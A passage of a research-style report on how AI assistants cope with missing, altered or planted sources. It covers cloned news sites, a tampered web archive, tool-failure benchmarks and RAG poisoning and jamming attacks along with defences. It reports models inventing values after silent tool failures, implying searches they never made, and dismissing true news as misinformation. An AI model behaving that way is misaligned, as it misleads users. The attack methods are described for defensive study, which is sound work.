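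Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that began in 2022, did this on a much larger scale. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels nonprofit, exposed it that September and found copies of at least 17 news outlets, including Der Spiegel, Bild and The Guardian. The addresses usually combined a newspaper's name with a different ending, such as lemonde.ltd for lemonde.fr or washingtonpost.pm for washingtonpost.com. The copies used the newspapers' logos and layouts, and many of their links led to the genuine sites. The false articles mostly argued that sanctions were ruining Europe or that helping Ukraine was pointless. In 2023 the French government reported a copy of its foreign ministry's website that announced an invented tax to pay for aid to Ukraine.

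Meta and Western governments attributed the campaign to two Moscow companies, including the Social Design Agency, whose leaked files describe the imitation Wikipedias mentioned earlier. The copies took longer to remove than a planted article would, because the real newspapers didn't control them. The US Justice Department seized 32 of the campaign's web addresses in September 2024, more than two years after it began. The political scientist Thomas Rid, who studied files leaked from the agency, concluded that anxious Western coverage had given the campaign its biggest boost, so the number of copies seems a poor measure of its influence.

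A person or a program could have recognised the copies from several signs, most of which do not help with a hacked site.

| What to check | Copy of a newspaper's site | Newspaper's own site after a hack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web address | Differs from the newspaper's usual one | Correct |
| Registration date of the address | Recent | Old |
| Browser's padlock | Present, but confirms only the copy's own address | Present |
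| Article in the newspaper's own listings | Missing | Often present until editors remove it |
| Reporting by others who did not rely on the article | Missing | Missing |

Programs should be better than people at the first two checks. Software can compare every character of an address with a list of known publishers, and there is no reason for a search engine to credit lemonde.ltd with Le Monde's record. But if a passage later reaches the model with the name Le Monde and without the page's address, the model may attribute it to the real newspaper. Recording the origin of every passage, as Microsoft's service does, would prevent most such mistakes.

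The campaign's methods probably also kept many of the copies away from AI systems. The campaign brought readers in through advertisements and social media posts. Some of the links showed the false article only to visitors from the target country, so a crawler in an American data centre could have received a harmless page.

There is little evidence of chatbots repeating Doppelganger's articles. DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, but that site was the campaign's own news outlet. Meta AI's false answer about Le Point in NPR's 2026 test does show that a chatbot can mistake an imitation for the real publisher. The imitation was a video, so there was no newspaper address to check.

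### An archive that altered its own copies

Investigators often need saved copies of planted articles because editors delete the originals. Mandiant confirmed the cemetery story from a copy on archive.is, also known as archive.today, which saves web pages on request. The service is run by an anonymous operator and has no connection with the Internet Archive. In 2023, researchers at the University of Amsterdam found that it accounted for 44% of the archived links in a collection of fact-checks about the war in Ukraine.

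In January 2026, archive.today began attacking a blog by Jani Patokallio, who had investigated who was behind the service. Code on one of its pages made visitors' browsers send repeated requests to the blog, usually without the visitors knowing. On 7 February, Wikipedia's editors opened a formal discussion about whether to keep linking to the service. The main argument for keeping the links was that many of Wikipedia's sources survived only there.

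Eleven days later, editors found evidence that the operator had also changed saved pages. Jani Patokallio's name had replaced "Nora" in copies of a third person's blog post, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack*. This made it look as though Patokallio had written comments there. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) describes "Nora" as an alias of the operator. The alterations have since been reversed, but an editor had posted archived copies of the altered pages in the discussion.

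More than 200 editors took part in the discussion, which closed on 20 February. They agreed to stop using archive.today, remove the existing links and eventually block new ones. French Wikipedia also blocked the service. An administrator declined to block it across all Wikimedia projects, because one community's decision was not enough to justify that.

English Wikipedia had more than 695,000 links to the service on about 400,000 pages, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*. Editors can replace a link with the original page if it is still online, with a copy in another archive, or with a source that needs no archive, such as a printed book. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that 15% of the links were irreplaceable, which would be about 104,000.

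One editor objected afterwards that there was only one known case of tampering, in unusual circumstances. Mitchsavl replied that the operator had a history of misconduct, including running an unapproved bot that added links to the service. Mitchsavl had earlier asked another editor how anyone could trust an operator who altered pages in a dispute not to alter many more. The earlier argument is better, because a saved page is useful as evidence only if nobody has changed it, and readers often have no original to compare it with. But the ban has left some true statements in Wikipedia without a source that a reader or an AI system can open. A page on archive.today can't settle a dispute by itself, but it can still lead to other evidence.

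In 2025 the journalist Henk van Ess found chatbots using such archives to get around newspapers' paywalls. In one case, ChatGPT retrieved an Economist article through archive.today. No account of the tampering reports that an AI system repeated the altered text. The accounts also don't state how long the altered copies were online, so there is no way to estimate how many programs could have read them.

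As for the Kaunas cemetery story, nothing suggests that the operator altered that copy, and news media had reported the break-in separately.

### The worm at Wikimedia

On 5 March 2026, two weeks after the vote on archive.today, Wikimedia had a security failure while Wikimedia Foundation staff were reviewing scripts that volunteers had written to customise the site. One employee loaded hundreds of these scripts from an account with extensive permissions, according to a volunteer's comment in Wikimedia Phabricator's *User and site scripts are globally disabled* (2026). Among them was a dormant computer worm, a malicious script that could copy itself to other accounts.

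Accounts with advanced permissions then began posting a Russian message meaning "closing the project" across Meta-Wiki, where Wikimedia's volunteers coordinate. The code was active for 23 minutes and also deleted pages on Meta-Wiki, according to the foundation's statement, which a user reposted in MalwareTips' *Wikipedia hit by self-propagating JavaScript worm that vandalized pages* (2026). The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2026) cites a count of about 3,996 modified pages and 85 accounts whose personal scripts the worm had replaced.

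The foundation stopped the spread by making all its wikis read-only, for about two hours by its own account. Pingoru's *Wikimedia incident* (2026), a copy of the public status timeline, shows the investigation starting at 15:36 UTC and editing restored by 17:09. Staff could undo the worm's edits without returning the whole database to an earlier state, so volunteers lost no saved work. The foundation said it had no reason to believe an outsider was attacking.

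The false messages appeared under the names of trusted users, so a program that judged edits by the account's reputation would have let them through. They were also absurd, which made them easy to spot. They would not have caused a false answer to a question about the bridge in town X, and none of these reports mentions an AI system repeating the message.

For such a person, the emergency measure of making the wikis read-only mattered more than the vandalism, because it stopped anyone from updating or correcting articles about the war in Iran, then in its first week.

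### What edit histories catch

Wikipedia stores every version of an article, with the time of each change and the account that made it. Volunteers watch the list of recent changes, automated programs undo obvious vandalism within minutes, and almost anyone can restore an earlier version. German Wikipedia normally shows readers the last version that an experienced editor has reviewed. This keeps readers from seeing most vandalism, but it also delays true updates from new contributors, who may be the first to report an event such as a bridge collapse.

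Plausible errors last much longer than crude ones. On Chinese Wikipedia, one user spent about ten years writing some 200 articles of largely invented Russian history before a novelist noticed in 2022. An editor writing in The Signpost searched English Wikipedia for citations of the first thousand papers in PubMed, a medical database, and found hundreds of articles citing a paper unrelated to their subject. An article about a fish, for example, cited a 1975 paper on the use of a sedative in sexual disorders. The editor blames chatbots, which learned to include PubMed numbers because good articles have them, without learning which paper each number identifies. Wikipedia's edit histories had recorded all of these changes, but nobody had checked them. The Pravda network's links accumulated in much the same way.

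Even when a false story is withdrawn quickly, a crawler may already have copied it. A crawler that visits a news page once an hour would have about an 8% chance of catching the tv3.lt story, which was online for five minutes, and about a 13% chance of catching PAP's first report, which was online for eight. If it did, its index would keep the false text until the next visit, an hour later. A crawler that visits every ten minutes would be more likely to catch the story but would also replace it sooner. On average, both indexes would hold the false version for as long as the website did.

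News sites could make these mistakes easier to correct. Most do not publish an edit history, and when editors simply delete a planted story, a returning crawler gets an error page that doesn't show whether the story was false or the site has a fault. PAP's public withdrawals were more useful, because an AI company could have matched them to the false reports and removed its copies. A newspaper can make this possible by replacing a planted story with a dated correction at the same address.

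An assistant can also use Wikipedia's edit histories by preferring a version that has stood unchallenged for several hours. This works well for the year the bridge opened, which doesn't change. But if somebody asks whether the bridge is still standing, the older version may be out of date.

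## What AI systems do when evidence is missing, old or wrong

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a bridge is still standing, and the transport ministry's page does not load. The assistant can try another source, such as the regional newspaper, or tell the user that it found nothing current. It can also answer from its training data, in which the bridge is intact, or invent a result, for example by writing that the ministry lists the bridge as open. An answer from training data misleads the user if the bridge has since fallen. An invented result is worse because it attributes to the ministry a claim the ministry never made.

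Researchers have measured these responses by giving models tools designed to fail. Most of the tests use simulated business tools, such as booking systems, instead of news sites, so their percentages would not apply to questions about a war. The percentages are more useful for comparing kinds of failure.

### When the tool reports an error

Many faults are temporary, and trying again is enough. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested two models that are now well out of date, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in 1,280 attempts at small tasks such as booking a meeting or a flight. In part of the experiment, tools timed out, refused requests because of a rate limit or returned incomplete data. A plain agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), and an agent that also reviewed its own failed attempts recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). With so few faults, the gap could be due to chance, but there is no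 sign that the reviews helped.

Retrying doesn't help if the source stays down. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) examined what a model tells the user in that case. The researchers wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as the balance of a particular bank account, and made Gemini 2.5 Flash look up each answer with a tool. The tool never returned a usable value, however often the model tried, so the only honest reply was that the lookup had failed.

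The researchers called a reply dishonest if it presented a value that the tool had not properly supplied. They also counted false excuses, such as a claim that the model could not access account balances when it had a tool for doing so. Their main results cover the 688 questions that the tool should have been able to answer, about 86 for each kind of failure.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
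| --- | --- |
| A server error | 0.0% |
| A timeout error | 0.0% |
| "OK", with the response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", without the field that the question asked about | 14.0% |
| "OK", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "OK", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with the word "redacted" in place of the value | 45.3% |

With 172 errors in the test, the true rate after an error could still be a percent or two, but the difference from the other rows is far too large to be due to chance. Gemini reported failures honestly when the tool labelled them as failures, but did so much less reliably when it had to detect them itself.

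Gemini's 45.3% includes replies that repeated a garbled string as if it were the balance or read missing data as zero, as well as replies that made up a number. A customer would notice a balance made of random symbols but could easily believe a balance of zero. Only one of the 5,111 replies passed on a value and warned that it might be unreliable.

The "OK" rows are more worrying for an assistant that searches the web, because a search also returns no error when a page is missing from the index or the stored copy is out of date.

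Sethi and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a simple instruction that made the model write, before its answer, whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". Dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. An instruction to check the result, without the label, reduced them only to 6.5%. The label probably helps because a model instructed to answer needs a permitted alternative to answering. None of the nine software kits for building agents that they examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

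Every lookup in this experiment failed, so the results don't measure how often the new instruction would make a model reject good data. The label also depends on the model recognising the failure. A model can recognise a garbled balance, but a ministry page that wrongly lists a bridge as open looks like any other page.

### Why a silent failure does more damage

An agent planning a family's drive out of town X might check the ministry's database for open bridges, work out a route, book a hotel across the river and tell the family when to leave. If the database returns an error, the agent has no bridge to put into the route and must do something else. If the database returns yesterday's "open" for a bridge that is now gone, the agent can still complete every later step, and nothing in the finished plan suggests a problem.

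Ordinary safeguards don't help much either. Software usually retries or switches to a backup when it receives an error code, but it receives none when a source returns a wrong value as if it were a normal answer. The Wikidata servers that kept returning day-old facts in May 2026 were dangerous for the same reason. To catch the wrong value, the agent would have to compare it with something else, and it has no particular reason to do so.

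Error messages also help users see which answers to distrust. When one lookup in ten fails with an error message, the user gets nine good answers and knows which one is missing. Without the message, the user gets ten answers, one of them wrong, and has to either trust or doubt them all.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of failure. The researchers gave ten models 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, which the models had to find by searching. Every task needed at least five tool calls, each supplying information for a later one. The researchers then replaced some of the necessary tools with broken ones, always leaving at least one way to finish the task. Some replacements returned an error message. Others returned a wrong value, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund, or did a related job, such as looking up the order instead of the refund.

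For all four models in this comparison, accuracy was lowest when the replacements silently returned wrong values. On average, 12.0% of the agents' tool calls used an unreliable value from an earlier step when the failures were silent, compared with 9.7% when the tools reported errors. That difference is modest, but one bad value early in a task can make later steps wrong too.

This test probably understates the harm from deliberate alteration. A refund status of "tuna" ought to be easy to catch, but an attacker who altered a ministry's database would write a normal value such as "open".

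In the study, GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of the tasks with no tools blocked but only 11.4% in the severest setting, which left open only the longest route to the answer. Silent errors contributed to this drop, but it mainly reflects difficulty with long detours. In failed runs with blocked tools, the agents already had a useful tool available before 71% of their unproductive calls, but they tended to pick tools they had found more recently. Telling an agent to keep going after a wrong answer raised accuracy by less than five percentage points for most models. An assistant that found the regional newspaper early in its search might similarly fail to go back to it once the ministry's site stopped responding.

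Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result in *When Tools Fail*, using a different design. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on their benchmark, ToolMaze, running each of its 400 tasks without faults and with four kinds of fault. A faulty tool returned either an error code or a properly formatted but wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock, and each of these faults could be temporary or permanent. They counted it as a recovery if the model retried after a temporary fault, switched to another tool after a permanent one, or stopped when no other tool existed.

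The table gives the average recovery rates when the models had a written warning that tools might fail.

| | Tool returns an error | Tool returns a wrong result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary fault | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent fault | 38% | 18% |

Most of the gap in the first row exists because retrying is an obvious response to an error message but not to an answer that looks complete. The 38% is also low. In the study by Sethi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash was honest about errors, but admitting that a lookup failed is much easier than finding the information elsewhere.

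The warning made a large difference to some models. On tasks with a temporary silent fault, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 6.75% to 43.25%, compared with about 71% when nothing was broken. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 5.75% to 27.75%. These models can evidently spot many wrong results, but they mostly don't check for them unless warned.

### Skipped lookups and ignored results

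A model can also fail to use a working source. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 questions about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. Of these, 750 required a tool, which returned a value that differed from what the model probably remembered, such as a new share price. The other 250 required no tool. The tools always worked, so the test did not cover outages.

The best model, Grok 4.3, called the tool and used its result correctly in 86.3% of the cases that needed a tool. For 18 of the 19 models, the most common failure was skipping the lookup. Claude Sonnet 4.5 skipped it in 15.6% of cases and ignored the result in another 4.4%. GPT-5.4 Mini skipped it in 14.2% and ignored the result in 5.5%. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model, which ignored the result in 30.4% of cases and skipped the lookup in 20.6%, though it called a tool for almost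 every question that did not need one.

Invented results were rare, at most 2.4% for any model Soni ranked. Sethi and colleagues found higher rates, but the two findings are compatible because a model has little need to invent a value when it has just received a usable one. One small model that Soni left out of the ranking never successfully called a tool, but in several cases it worded its answer as if a named tool had supplied the figures.

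To answer correctly in ToolFailBench, a model must believe the tool even when its memory disagrees, but in PlanBench-XL and ToolMaze it often has to doubt what the tool returned. No fixed rule about whether to trust the tool or the memory works for all three. For example, if a page reports that the bridge in town X has fallen, the model can't use its memory of an intact bridge to judge the report, because a true report and a planted one would both contradict that memory.

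### The morning of Maduro's capture

A skipped lookup also best explains the errors on 3 January 2026, when Wired asked several chatbots about the US capture of Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity denied that it had happened. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, adds that Claude and Google did not make this mistake. Reliable reporting was available that day, including *Fact-checking Donald Trump following U.S. attacks on Venezuela* by Jacobson and Ramirez Uribe (2026), which reported the capture for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

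In an answer the Tow Center quotes in CJR, Perplexity told the user that credible reporting and official records did not support the question's premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". It said any sensational claims the user had seen were probably misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. ChatGPT likewise attributed the supposed confusion to things like "sensational headlines" and misinformation on social media.

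Both systems seem to have answered from memory, but Perplexity's wording would lead a reader to think that someone had checked the latest reports and found nothing. The remark about misinformation could also make the reader distrust the genuine news reports that would have corrected the error. Stating plainly that the information ended in late 2025 would have been much less harmful.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because a model's training data ends on a certain date. The Tow Center blamed the decision not to search. It considers such a failure on a simple question about current events a product defect, because OpenAI and Perplexity both advertise live search. The Tow Center's view seems fair, since users cannot see how a company routes their questions and so can't be expected to correct for its mistakes.

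Perplexity spokesman Jesse Dwyer gave Wired a different explanation, saying that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore spent less computing power on it. Perplexity did not explain what had triggered the flag. If surprising questions are more likely to trigger it, the filter would fail most often just after extraordinary events.

This was a handful of questions on one morning, so it cannot show how often chatbots make such errors. Nobody was attacking the news sites, but the same weakness would matter in an attack, because a system that never searches cannot detect that its sources are down.

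### Six chatbots and the day's news

A month later, a much larger study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), found that chatbots usually answer questions about current news correctly. From 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers collected new articles each day from six BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They turned the articles into 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details such as a figure, a place or a quotation, and put each question to six chatbots with web search, usually within a day of the article's publication.

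The researchers also asked four of the chatbots 100 English questions each, all containing a false premise. For instance, one article gave an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform, but the altered question attributed it to the Heritage Foundation.

| Chatbot | Correct on ordinary questions | Noticed the false premise | Correct despite the false premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
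| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 36% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The ordinary questions favoured the chatbots in several ways. They stated the date and asked for a specific recent detail, which gave the system a strong hint to search. Wired's question about Maduro may have lacked such a hint. The facts were also easy to find, either in BBC stories or in other outlets. The chatbots only had to pick one of five answers, and when the researchers removed the options in a one-day check in April, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average. Gemini 3 Flash's narrow lead means little because the same model wrote the questions.

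Even so, answering nine out of ten questions correctly about events from the same day is impressive. It makes the Maduro errors look like a failure to use an ability these products generally have.

Most of the remaining errors happened while the chatbots were looking for evidence. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in another 32.7% it found a source on the right subject that gave a different detail. For example, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while English-language maritime reports gave 10–12%. A chatbot that read only the English reports would answer wrongly and cite a genuine source, which is a silent failure that involves no attacker or fault. In 8.2% of the errors, the chatbot had the right evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs.

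Every chatbot was least accurate in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other five languages. The models interpreted the questions correctly and wrote fluent Hindi, but they often used English sources instead of local reporting. They cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap comes from the questions, because BBC Hindi covers more local stories. The researchers also sent all their queries from the United States, which may have pushed the search results towards English. But the pattern fits the propaganda audits, in which chatbots were weakest where coverage was thin. If an outage removed local Hindi news sites, a chatbot might use more English sources, and its user would see an equally fluent answer.

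Suzgun and colleagues tested how much the chatbots depended on search by switching it off for the American and Canadian questions. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring the effect of losing news sources. The chatbots still scored above the 20% expected from guessing, because many new stories concern people and situations already in their training data. They had to choose an answer, so the experiment doesn't show how many would otherwise have said that they could not check.

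On 3 January, two systems rejected a true premise about Maduro because it conflicted with their memory. In February, GPT-5 made the opposite error, accepting 64% of the false premises, and its 19% accuracy was barely better than guessing among six options. Making a chatbot more sceptical of surprising questions may lead it to reject more true premises, while making it more accepting may lead it to accept more false ones. Only evidence from a fresh search can reduce both kinds of error.

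Noticing a false premise and answering correctly were also separate skills. Claude noticed the problem in 78% of the questions but often failed to choose the right answer. Grok noticed fewer false premises but found the correct facts more often. Claude's behaviour may still be safer in a crisis, because its user at least learns that something is wrong with the question. The test used only 100 artificial questions per model, all in English, so its results are weak evidence of how often real users would get a bad answer.

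### Newer models and the missing outage test

Chatbots with search have improved quickly at answering questions about the news. On an earlier test of current news questions, the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024, according to Suzgun and colleagues. The BBC study used different questions, but a rise to about 95% is too large to dismiss.

Improvement in handling bad evidence has been slower. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models search tasks in which the tools returned errors, incomplete results or misleading material. The older GPT-4.1 scored 0.29 with working tools and 0.27 with faulty ones, while the newer GPT-5.2 fell from 0.49 to 0.37. GPT-5.2 was not less sensitive to faults, since its score dropped more, but it still did better with faulty tools than GPT-4.1 did with working ones, which is progress for users.

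Zhu and colleagues found a similar imbalance among six models whose sizes are public. A model ten times larger completed about 18 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks, but its recovery rate was only about 5 points higher. The sample is small and the models differ in more than size, but the result suggests that developers should not expect larger models to solve this problem without specific training.

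AI companies have released stronger models since these tests, and some of the weaknesses may already be smaller. This is plausible because adding a single instruction or warning had large effects, and companies can do that without waiting for a better model. However, the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are a reason for caution, because both were capable models that handled silent faults badly until somebody warned them.

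These tests also leave out the conditions of an attack. PlanBench-XL always keeps one working route to the answer. When ToolMaze offers several equivalent tools, it never breaks all of them at once. This makes sense for testing whether an agent can find a way around a fault, but a shared failure could take down the ministry, the newspaper and the news agency together. The agent would then need to recognise that it had no working route to the answer. A few ToolMaze tasks test this by offering no alternative, but they use simulated tools and include no competing false reports.

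None of the studies described here removed real sources during a live crisis. The news sites were working during the BBC study, and reports were available on the morning of Maduro's capture. An AI company could test this without taking any website offline. On a busy news day, it could block a region's official sites and main newspapers from a private test copy of its assistant, then compare the answers with those of the normal version. This would show how often the assistant found another good source, said it couldn't find one, answered from its training data or repeated false claims from the pages that remained. Outside researchers could do part of this with a search service that lets them exclude sites, but they could not see how the company's own product decides when to search.

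## Planted documents, and comparing sources to resist them

An assistant that loses its usual sources has to work with whatever pages remain, and some of those may be false. Security researchers have mostly studied a deliberate version of this problem, called poisoning, in which an attacker picks a question in advance and adds documents written to change the answer. Their experiments use test collections instead of the live web, so they measure the effect of documents already planted, not how easily an attacker could plant them.

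### A few documents among millions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) described the attack that many later studies use for comparison. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents. The attacker knows the exact question, chooses a false answer to it, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and can add five documents to the collection. The attacker cannot read the other documents or query the model and, in the harder version of the test, knows nothing about the search component. In that version, with a collection of 2,681,468 genuine texts, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions.

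The size of the collection gave no protection, because the system reads only the few passages that best match the question. Five planted documents are only about two in every million in this collection, but they may be all that a system reads if it retrieves five passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later showed that one planted document per question can be enough.

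The 2024 experiments used models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are long out of date, but newer models don't seem much harder to fool. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on six models and three sets of questions. In a simple system, the attack succeeded 84% to 93% of the time, and the most recent models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max, did barely better than Llama 2. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates of 89% to 91% on three open models with no defence in place. Neither study tested the leading assistants of late 2026. But better reasoning can help only so much when a model is given only false evidence, and a model that looks things up is supposed to favour what it finds over what it learned in training.

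An attack's success rate can overstate how many users would be misled, because some tests count answers that also contain the correct claim. In one of Nie's tests of GPT-4o, 88% of the answers matched the attacker's claim and 33% contained the correct one, so at least a fifth must have contained both. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the correct answer was missing, and their rates were just as high.

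### One document that stops an answer

An attacker may want the system to give no answer at all. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, called this jamming and tested it with one planted document per question. Their attacker could question the system repeatedly and revise the document, but did not know which model the system used. Across six small and mid-sized open models, the document blocked 28% to 73% of the answers the system would otherwise have given. In those cases, the system replied that it lacked information or that an answer might be harmful, even though it had usually read four honest documents as well.

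Unlike a false answer, "I don't know" gives people no claim to check against other sources. If somebody jammed the question about the bridge in town X, the assistant might report that it had found nothing current even though it had read the town's notice. The user couldn't tell this from an honest report of an outage.

Models trained to be cautious may be easier to jam. Of the three models that Shafran and colleagues could compare with a public safety ranking, Llama 2 7B was both the most vulnerable and the best at avoiding toxic output. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but it is plausible that a model that often refuses is easier to push into refusing.

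These attacks had serious weaknesses. Documents prepared against one model stopped only 0% to 13% of answers from eight larger or commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks prepared directly against three commercial models stopped one to three answers out of ten, but that sample is too small to support firm conclusions. The planted text was also so unnatural that an automatic check could nearly always recognise it. Rewording the user's question cut the success rate to between 2% and 16%, and web assistants routinely reword questions before searching. Reading ten documents instead of five helped less, reducing the rate from 66% to 51% for one model and from 39% to 26% for another.

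Shafran and colleagues expected that attackers could learn to defeat the automatic check by writing more natural text. Later research has focused on false answers, and Xu and colleagues found that benchmarks mostly include forced refusals as one task among several. It is therefore much less clear how easily an attacker could jam current assistants than how easily one could mislead them.

### What splitting and re-ranking change

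Most early experiments simplified the search by storing each document whole and giving the model whatever the first search returned. Commercial systems usually cut documents into passages and then re-rank them, steps that companies added to improve answers rather than to stop attackers. In re-ranking, a fast search picks candidates from the whole collection, then a slower model compares each candidate with the question and keeps the best few.

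Nie and colleagues tested four attacks with and without these steps. The table shows the range of the attacks' success rates across six models and three question sets.

| Attack | Simple search | With splitting and re-ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| The RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| New attack by Nie and colleagues | 90–96% | 89–96% |

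Splitting can separate parts of a planted document that only worked in combination. Re-ranking favours passages that directly answer the question, which many planted passages did not do well. With both steps in place, the 2024 attack failed more than four times out of five.

The last row shows that an attack designed with splitting and re-ranking in mind overcomes most of this protection, succeeding almost as often as attacks on the simple system. The attacker also needs a model similar to the system's re-ranker to practise on, but does not need to know how the system splits its documents. Shorter passages helped a little, but the new attack still succeeded 70% to 77% of the time with the smallest passages and the less favourable of two ways of processing them. Four published defences reduced its success rate only to between 65% and 86%.

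Splitting and re-ranking are still worth having, since many attackers will use old methods. But a company that tests its system only against PoisonedRAG, which is out of date, could overestimate how well its defences work against newer attacks.

### From a test collection to the open web

In the experiments above, the attacker can add documents directly, which is realistic for a company's customer feedback, a shared document store or a site of user reviews. On the open web, an attacker has to publish a page, get a search engine to index it and outrank established sites. None of the experiments measured those steps. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, but volunteers would quickly undo many of those edits.

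A web attacker also can't be sure how people will phrase the question. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured how much this matters. They added five documents aimed at each question to two small scientific and medical collections and recorded what the search returned, without having a model answer. On 162 longer questions, an attacker who knew two of the question's words got a document into the top ten results 39.5% of the time, and one who knew four words did so 89.5% of the time. An attacker could guess four words of a question about a bridge collapse without much difficulty.

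Planted documents often rank alongside genuine ones instead of replacing them. When Sung's attacker knew the whole question, at least one planted document always reached the top ten in the scientific collection. But with a search that combined two methods, relevant genuine documents still appeared in the top ten for 55% of the questions, compared with 66% before the attack. The quality of the ranking fell by 40% to 62%, mostly because the planted documents took the top places. A system that read all ten results would therefore still have had genuine evidence for most of the questions it could have answered before.

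Conditions favor the attacker more in a crisis than in the laboratory. The test collections were full of established facts and usually contained the correct answer, whereas a data void may contain only one genuine page or none. The 90% figures probably overstate the risk for most questions people ask a web assistant, but they may be about right for a few obscure ones.

### Answering from each source separately

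If honest evidence usually survives, a system can protect itself by comparing its sources. The simplest way is to give the model all the pages at once and ask it to weigh them, but one well-written false page can then influence how the model treats the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model process each page separately.

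Suppose the search for the bridge in town X would normally return six passages. Four report that the bridge has fallen, and two are about the history of the river. An attacker then gets one false passage into the results, which says the bridge is open and, at worst, pushes out one of the honest reports. The system now has three honest reports, two useless passages and one false one, and it proceeds as follows:

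1. It divides the passages into groups that do not overlap. In this example, each passage is its own group.
2. It asks the model the question once for each group, showing it only that group.
3. It extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. "Fallen" gets three, "open" gets one, and the useless passages add nothing.
4. It discards keywords below a set count, here two, so only "fallen" remains.
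5. It gives the remaining keywords to the model, without the passages, and the model writes the final answer.

Even if the false passage repeated its claim a hundred times, or included an instruction to ignore every other source, it would affect only one of the six answers. Xiang and colleagues also describe a version for longer texts, in which the system combines the groups' predictions each time it chooses the next word. A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, so if the system averages the probabilities from ten groups, one corrupted group can move the average by at most 0.1.

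These limits make a proof possible. Let M(r, a) be a score for how well a response r matches the correct answer a. A defence is τ-robust for a question if M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every response r′ that an attacker could cause by planting up to k′ passages among the k that the system reads. If the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, τ = 1 means that no set of up to k′ planted passages can make the system answer wrongly. An attacker could write infinitely many different passages, but each can change the counts by only a limited amount, so the researchers can work out the worst case.

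In the bridge example, if a second false passage pushed out another accurate report, the vote would be tied at two each and both keywords would reach the final step. A third would make it three to one in favour of "open". Because each planted passage can add a false vote and remove a true one, it can change the margin by two.

On a set of news questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, slightly more than the 69% of an undefended system. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever a small number of planted passages contained, usually one among ten. According to Xu and colleagues, the share of questions with this guarantee rises to about 70% when the questions are multiple choice, where no two answers can mean the same thing in different words. Against actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, RobustRAG cut the attacks'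 success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee requires useful honest passages to outnumber the planted ones. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that otherwise even a person could not find the right answer from the passages alone. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when this condition fails, by planting five passages for a system that read five. The PoisonedRAG attack then succeeded against RobustRAG 59% to 74% of the time. Against ReliabilityRAG, another method with a proof for a limited number of planted passages, it succeeded 91% to 96% of the time, which was no better than having no defence. These results do not contradict either proof, but they show how little protection remains once the attacker has the majority. An outage of the honest sites can give the attacker that majority without any further planting.

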